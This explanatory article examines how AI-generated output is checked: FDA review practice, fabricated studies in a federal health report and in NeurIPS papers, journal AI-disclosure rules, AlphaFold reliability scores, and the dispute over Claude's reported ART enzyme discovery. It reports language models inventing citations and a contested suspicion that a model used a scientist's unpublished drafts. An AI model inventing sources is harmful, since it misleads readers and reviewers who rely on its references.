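Retrieval should reduce invention, but a model can still misread a passage or leave one out. The FDA said in May 2026 that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would remove most of the benefit, since reviewers would have to read everything a summary covers to be sure it omits nothing important. They probably check only part of it. Suppose a summary cites 40 studies and two of them don't exist. A reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 24% chance of finding at least one of the two, and one who looks up 20 would still miss both about a quarter of the time. It therefore makes sense to check that every reference exists and use sampling only for the slower job of checking what each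 study found.

Checking AI output also takes staff, and the health department cut roughly 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, though it later brought some employees back. A time-saving tool appeals most to a short-staffed office, which is also least able to verify the tool's output.

### What "assistive capacity" settles

In November 2026 the FDA said its staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). For food safety, the agency added that the outputs will inform its experts' analysis, not replace it. Elsa carried similar disclaimers in 2025, including one that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa for final decisions.

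This policy limits Elsa to supporting decisions rather than making them, but "assistive" is as vague as PathAI's original claim that its software "aids the pathologist". It could mean finding a document or writing the first draft of a safety review, and a mistake in the draft is much harder to notice.

The FDA's demand on Purolea is more specific because it names who must clear each output. The difference is partly justified, since several people normally work on a drug application and the applicant can object if a reviewer cites a study that doesn't exist. Purolea's documents had no such second reader. But this safeguard is unlikely to catch errors that favor the applicant, who has no reason to complain about a summary that leaves out a sign of liver damage.

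Two councils now oversee the FDA's use of AI, one for external policy and the other for internal operations. Akin's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* had already described a similar pair in July 2025. Councils can set rules for verification but can't verify individual summaries. They could help outsiders more by publishing how often reviewers find errors in the output of Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant. Fakhouri thinks the FDA still says too little about how its reviewers use AI.

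The FDA has lost Makary, Walsh and its acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. Fakhouri saw signs that each division might go back to running its own AI projects. In September the health department made Jared Seehafer the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. His appointment gives the agency's AI work a senior leader again.

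Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced on 30 November that Sara Brenner would replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for permanent commissioner earlier that month. Some analysts now expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

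So far there is no sign that these changes have altered the "assistive" policy, but it may be easy to change. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) warns that Makary-era policies are more vulnerable to reversal where the FDA announced them without formal guidance or rulemaking. This presumably applies to a statement about how the agency's own staff should use software.

### Missing studies in a federal health report

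In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, which Kennedy chaired and which included the FDA commissioner, published a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report's more than 500 footnotes did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that she had not written the paper on adolescent mental health that the report credited to her.

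The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. Formatting issues are unlikely to explain a citation to a paper that its listed author never wrote, though they can explain a broken link or a wrong page number.

The Washington Post found better evidence of AI's role. Some of the web links in the footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to references, so someone very likely used an OpenAI product to gather at least some of the sources. The tags don't establish that the product invented the seven missing studies or that AI wrote any of the report's text, although language models are known to invent studies. When reporters asked whether the commission had used AI, the White House referred them to the health department.

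Nobody caught the invented studies before publication, whether a person or an AI made them up. At a minute per footnote, one person could have checked that every source existed in about nine hours. A report can evidently carry the names of senior officials without anyone having done this check.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows who accepted responsibility for a document, but not what that person read or compared. Suppose 20% of AI-drafted procedures have a serious gap. A careful reviewer signs 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones, so about 5% of the signed procedures have a gap. A careless reviewer signs everything, so 20% of the signed procedures have one. An inspector who sees only the signed copies can't tell which reviewer was careful.

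Rejected drafts would distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves procedures without checking them, but a company that keeps only final versions discards this evidence. If a careful reviewer rejects one procedure in five, the chance of approving 50 in a row is about 1 in 70,000. A file of 50 approvals and no rejections would suggest that nobody was checking, unless the drafts were much better than assumed.

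In an article on Mondaq, a law firm advises companies to keep written procedures for validating AI output, define who must sign off, and maintain audit trails that show reviewers finding and fixing gaps. The audit trails are the most informative of the three.

| Record | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original draft, with the software version and instructions | What the reviewer changed | Whether anyone read the unchanged parts |
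| A checklist of legal requirements prepared without the AI | That the reviewer looked for omissions | Whether the checklist is complete |
| The source opened for each reference or figure, with a note of what it supports | That the evidence exists and says what the document claims | Whether the AI left out contrary evidence |
| Errors found, corrections made and drafts rejected | That review changed the output | How many errors the reviewer missed |
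| The reviewer's training and the time spent | Whether a competent review was possible | Whether it happened |

These records take time to keep, and people can fill them in mechanically. A language model can also write a convincing review log, so the document system should record times and changes automatically. Keeping all five records would be excessive for a summary of meeting notes, but not for a production record or a safety review.

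The only figure the table still lacks is the number of errors a reviewer misses. A company or agency can measure this by planting known errors, including missing steps, in some drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches before anyone uses the documents. A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 would have an estimated detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The planted errors need to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who catches misspelt drug names might still overlook a missing process validation.

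## How journals and databases treat machine-generated findings

Journal editors usually see only the finished manuscript, not the rejected drafts, so journals have concentrated on holding named people responsible for its contents. Structural biologists instead keep predicted protein structures separate from measured ones, so that readers know which kind of evidence they have. They began doing this years before today's chatbots existed.

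### Who answers for a paper

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Recommendations* many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A language model might meet the first two conditions, but it can't be accountable, because it loses nothing if the paper is wrong. *Nature*, *Science* and *JAMA* all ruled out AI authors in January 2023, and the ICMJE followed in May.

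The table gives the main rules that the four adopted in 2023 and 2024.

| | What authors must disclose | AI in peer review |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | How they used AI, in the cover letter and in the paper | Reviewers need the journal's permission, and must not upload a manuscript where confidentiality isn't assured |
| *Nature* | Use of a language model, normally in the methods section, except for copy-editing | Reviewers should not upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, and should declare any AI help in assessing a paper's claims |
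| *Science* | The tool, its version and the full prompt | Reviewers may not use AI to generate or write a review |
| *JAMA* | The tool, version, manufacturer, dates and purpose, except for basic checks of grammar or spelling | Reviewers may not enter a manuscript into a chatbot, and must disclose other uses |

In 2023, *Science* first treated AI-written text as misconduct, then in November began to allow it if authors disclosed it. The journal also requires authors to provide the full prompt. This is the most useful of the disclosure rules for judging a machine-generated hypothesis, because a prompt can show how much of the idea came from the person who wrote the prompt.

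### What the rules leave to ordinary review

Suppose a model proposes 200 drug targets, a laboratory tests ten, and one works. If the scientists write the paper themselves, take full responsibility for the text, and disclose every detail of the model's use listed in the table, they meet the AI rules of all four bodies. Those rules don't require them to report how many other targets the model proposed or how many failed. The journal's ordinary reviewers have to judge whether the successful result is a real effect or due to chance, and must ask for controls and replication as they would for any other claim.

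That division is sensible because a claim needs the same experiment whether a person or a model proposed it. But reviewers seldom repeat experiments, so the only check a published paper has passed is usually an expert's reading. In May 2026, *Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, as well as an editorial on why AI needs human scientists. Its rules for authors already hold people responsible for the work, however much of it a model did.

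### Invented references and missing disclosures

References are the easiest part of a paper to check, so they give some idea of how well accountability works. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 citations. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Many of the real citations contained substantive errors, such as a wrong date or journal.

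Linardon and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o on three mental disorders. The model invented about 20% of 176 citations. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less studied. New hypotheses also tend to concern subjects with little literature, so a model may invent more of the citations it gives to support them. All three models are now old, and a model that searches the web should invent fewer papers.

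These experiments measured raw output, before any author had a chance to correct it. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported on 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It found about 100 invented citations in 51 of them, roughly 1% of the papers. GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. The invented citations remained even though the authors had taken responsibility for their papers and several reviewers had read each one.

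The organisers of NeurIPS replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. They're right, and a paper with perfect references can still report a false result. An invented citation is better evidence of how carefully the authors worked than of whether their main claim is true. If they didn't open the papers they cite, they may have left other things unchecked too.

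Many authors also ignore the disclosure rules. The American Association for Cancer Research ran detection software on manuscripts submitted to its journals, and Daniel Evanko presented the results in September 2025. The software flagged AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but fewer than a quarter of those abstracts' authors had disclosed using AI, although the publisher required it. The software also flagged 5% of reviewers' reports. In late 2023, the association banned reviewers from using language models. The flagged share of reports then halved, but it rose again within months.

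In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They also searched the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed any use of AI.

Detection software makes mistakes, and some authors may have used AI only for copy-editing that their journal exempts from disclosure. Even so, the gap between detected and disclosed AI use is far too wide for readers to assume that work without a disclosure was done without AI. A journal that required authors to disclose the origin of a hypothesis would learn little, because it would rely on the same authors to comply, and software can't detect from the text where an idea came from.

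### Separate archives for predicted structures

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the worldwide public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. In October 2006 it stopped accepting models based only on computation. Structures must be based on experimental measurements, typically made by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein or by imaging frozen molecules with an electron microscope. Since 2008 crystallographers have also had to deposit their measurements, so that others can check how well each structure fits the data.

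Other databases hold computed models. ModelArchive accepts them from individual researchers, and the AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, roughly a thousand for every structure in the PDB. The PDB's American website has displayed many of these predictions since 2022 but labels them as computed models, so users can search them alongside experimental structures without confusing the two.

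The rule classifies a structure by how it was obtained, which a curator can establish at deposit without judging whether the structure is correct. Measured structures can also be wrong. Geoffrey Chang's group retracted five papers after finding that its own software had swapped two columns of data and inverted the structures. An outsider could expose the mistake because a rival group had measured a related protein. If unlabelled predictions had filled the same archive, a biologist comparing two similar structures might not have known whether either had been measured.

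### A confidence score for every amino acid

Each AlphaFold prediction comes with an estimate of its reliability. The main score, pLDDT, predicts how well the surroundings of each amino acid would match an experimental structure. The true score is based on the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours within 15 ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) in the predicted and experimental structures. It is the average of the shares of distances that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If those shares are 80%, 90%, 96% and 98%, the score is 91 out of 100.

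The database labels a pLDDT score above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. Because pLDDT is a local score, it can be high throughout a protein even when the protein's two halves are wrongly oriented relative to each other. AlphaFold gives a second score, the predicted aligned error, for that problem.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested how far people should trust these predictions. Their title states the conclusion: *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. They compared predictions with electron-density maps, the closest thing to raw evidence in crystallography, which show where the electrons in a crystal are and so where the atoms must be. They had calculated the 102 maps without using the structures in the PDB, so a prediction that disagreed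 with a map disagreed with the measurements, not merely with another scientist's interpretation of them.

The researchers scored the fit between model and map as a correlation, where 1 is perfect. The PDB structures averaged 0.86 and the AlphaFold predictions 0.56. Some of the gap came from gentle warping over long distances, with the local details roughly right. Bending the predictions to remove the warping raised their average to 0.67, closing a little over a third of the gap. The rest came from differences in the local path of the protein chain and the positions of its side chains.

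Protein flexibility explains much of the disagreement between AlphaFold's predictions and experimental structures, but not all of it. Because proteins flex, two correct structures of the same protein may differ. Terwilliger and colleagues checked this with proteins that scientists had crystallised in two different arrangements. The two experimental structures typically differed by 0.6 Å, while a prediction typically differed from the experimental structure by 1.0 Å.

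Many predictions matched their maps remarkably well, and the researchers call them "exceptionally useful hypotheses". But some were wrong even where AlphaFold was very confident. According to the documentation for Phenix, crystallography software that several of the same researchers develop, about 10% of amino acids with a pLDDT over 90 are off by more than 2 Å. A hydrogen bond between a drug and a protein is only about 3 Å long, so an error of that size where the drug binds could mislead a chemist.

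The version of AlphaFold in that study also left out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that bind to a protein. AlphaFold 3 (Abramson and colleagues, 2024) can include them, and it placed the bound molecule within 2 Å of its true position in about 76% of 428 test cases. Masters and colleagues (2025) then altered the binding sites of proteins so the molecule should no longer fit. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often put it in the same place anyway, which suggests they had partly memorised where such molecules usually go.

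Imperfect predicted structures can be good enough for choosing which molecules to test. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, Lyu and colleagues (2024) used predicted and experimental structures of two receptors to choose molecules by computer, then made and tested them. Both kinds of structure led to similar proportions of hits. A paper about exactly how a drug binds its target would still need an experimental structure.

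### The enzyme system that Claude reported

A dispute in September 2026 raised both the journals' question of who deserves credit and responsibility and the structural biologists' question of what anyone had measured. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the AI company's new biology laboratory. The announcement credited the company's model, Claude, with having "autonomously discovered" the system. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

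*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours studying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA, in public DNA databases. They examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside the gene for one enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

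Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner protein of unknown function and the array of repeats, and occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein.

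Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks that people then made on part of the finding. The first used data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA that bacteria produced during infection by a virus called SA1. The data showed that the array had produced many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the array into *E. coli* and again found small RNAs, so the array can produce them without an infection.

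| Claim | Evidence at the time of the announcement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the two genes | Public DNA sequences | Anyone can check it |
| The repeats produce small RNAs | The 2022 infection data and the *E. coli* experiment | Supported |
| The enzyme makes DNA | None for this enzyme | Untested or unproven |
| The enzyme uses the small RNAs | Their position beside its gene | Hypothesis |
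| The system can edit genes | Its resemblance to CRISPR | Speculation |

Public statements went beyond this evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He was more careful at the UN Security Council, where he called the finding "preliminary", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. No outside scientist had reviewed the preprint. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or show how the system works.

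### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times report, carried by the Irish Times, 2026) gives the most detailed version of his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, in large viruses known as jumbo phages, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed a patent in 2023 that covers these and other reverse transcriptases and names him as a co-inventor.

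The group had published nothing on the systems. But Mestre had used Claude for years to write code and draft text, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about jumbotrons. In an Anadolu Agency interview published in Sabah as *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he said Claude could also access parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages. His group had analysed the same 2022 infection data a year before Anthropic's announcement, and had shared the result with Claude.

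Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. The patent doesn't seem to settle the dispute, because it covers the enzymes, whereas Anthropic claims the array and the partner protein, which Mestre told the New York Times his group had recognised more than a year earlier. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* dates the group's work on the RNA arrays to 2022, so published accounts of his timeline differ.

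Good evidence supports the claim that Mestre's group made the finding first. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years. That doesn't establish that Claude used the work. Mestre says he can't demonstrate that it did, and he thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

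### Credit for the finding

Published accounts only partly show how much people guided the search. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and gave the agents five examples, but The Irish Times notes that they didn't describe their precise prompts. Mestre told Anadolu Agency that experts had also prepared the data beforehand. Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work, and that the agents decided which leads to follow. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

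A rule like the one at *Science*, which asks for the full prompt, would have helped readers judge how much the software contributed here. An instruction to look for "interesting new examples" of an enzyme leaves the discovery largely to the software, whereas one to look for repeats beside enzymes in jumbo phages would have described most of the discovery in advance. Publishing the agents' complete logs would help more, because readers could see what led the agent to inspect that stretch of DNA.

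The logs couldn't rule out that Claude had learned of jumbotrons in training. Someone could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his results. If the older model also flagged the array, the suspicion would be much weaker, but if it didn't, that might only mean it was less capable.

Mestre doubts that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, since the RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. The scale of the search weakens this argument. If 950 agents split 200,000 enzymes evenly, each would handle about 210, or ten an hour. An exhaustive search finds rare things if it can recognise them, and software can recognise patterns like evenly spaced repeats. His stronger point is that what the two groups did next overlapped, although he concedes that people in the field do much the same things and that coincidences happen.

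By convention, scientific priority goes to whoever publishes first, which would favour Anthropic for the array. That convention rests on the assumption that the first group to publish had no access to the other group's unpublished drafts. Journals forbid reviewers to paste a manuscript into a chatbot because they fear this kind of leak, but their rules don't protect scientists who upload their own drafts. Mestre has said he will stop using Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools.

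### Whether the biology is right

Nobody in this dispute denies that the repeats exist. The agreement between Mestre's group and Claude is reassuring if they found the repeats separately, but if his drafts influenced the model, the two reports count as one finding. Any fault in the 2022 experiment would affect both analyses even if they were separate, so the *E. coli* test is stronger evidence for the small RNAs than the second analysis is.

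Anthropic and Mestre disagree about what the system is. Anthropic stresses its resemblance to CRISPR and says early experiments suggest that it might be programmable. Mestre told elDiarioAR that it is nothing like CRISPR. He thinks the systems are retrons, in which a reverse transcriptase copies a non-coding RNA into DNA, and that they could make large amounts of DNA for editing several genes at once.

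Who noticed the repeats first does not determine which account is right. Scientists could purify the enzyme, give it the small RNAs and see whether it makes matching DNA, using a disabled enzyme as the control. A positive result would support Mestre's interpretation, but showing what the DNA does for the virus would take further experiments, and using the system to edit a gene would take still more. Correctness is easier to separate from credit in mathematics. OpenAI faced a similar complaint about credit over its claimed solution to a famous problem, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line while the argument about credit continues.

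In November Anthropic reported a second result, on vaults, hollow protein shells of unknown function found in animal and plant cells. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) describes how Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein in simpler organisms and helped choose 44 genes to test. The scientists could purify protein from 15 of the genes, and electron microscopy showed that seven of those proteins formed vault-like structures. The other 29 genes were never properly tested, so the fairest success rate is seven of 15.

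Microscopy showed the shells that the proteins were claimed to form, which was stronger evidence than the company had for ART. Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist, considered this confirmation more significant than the list of candidates, which fitted earlier research. Some of the experiments Claude had suggested proved useless. The function of vaults remains unknown.

Mestre objected again, calling the overlap suspicious because he had been writing a program, also with Claude's help, to model how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses and repeated that its biologists can't see users' conversations. The two sides had not settled either dispute by 9 November.
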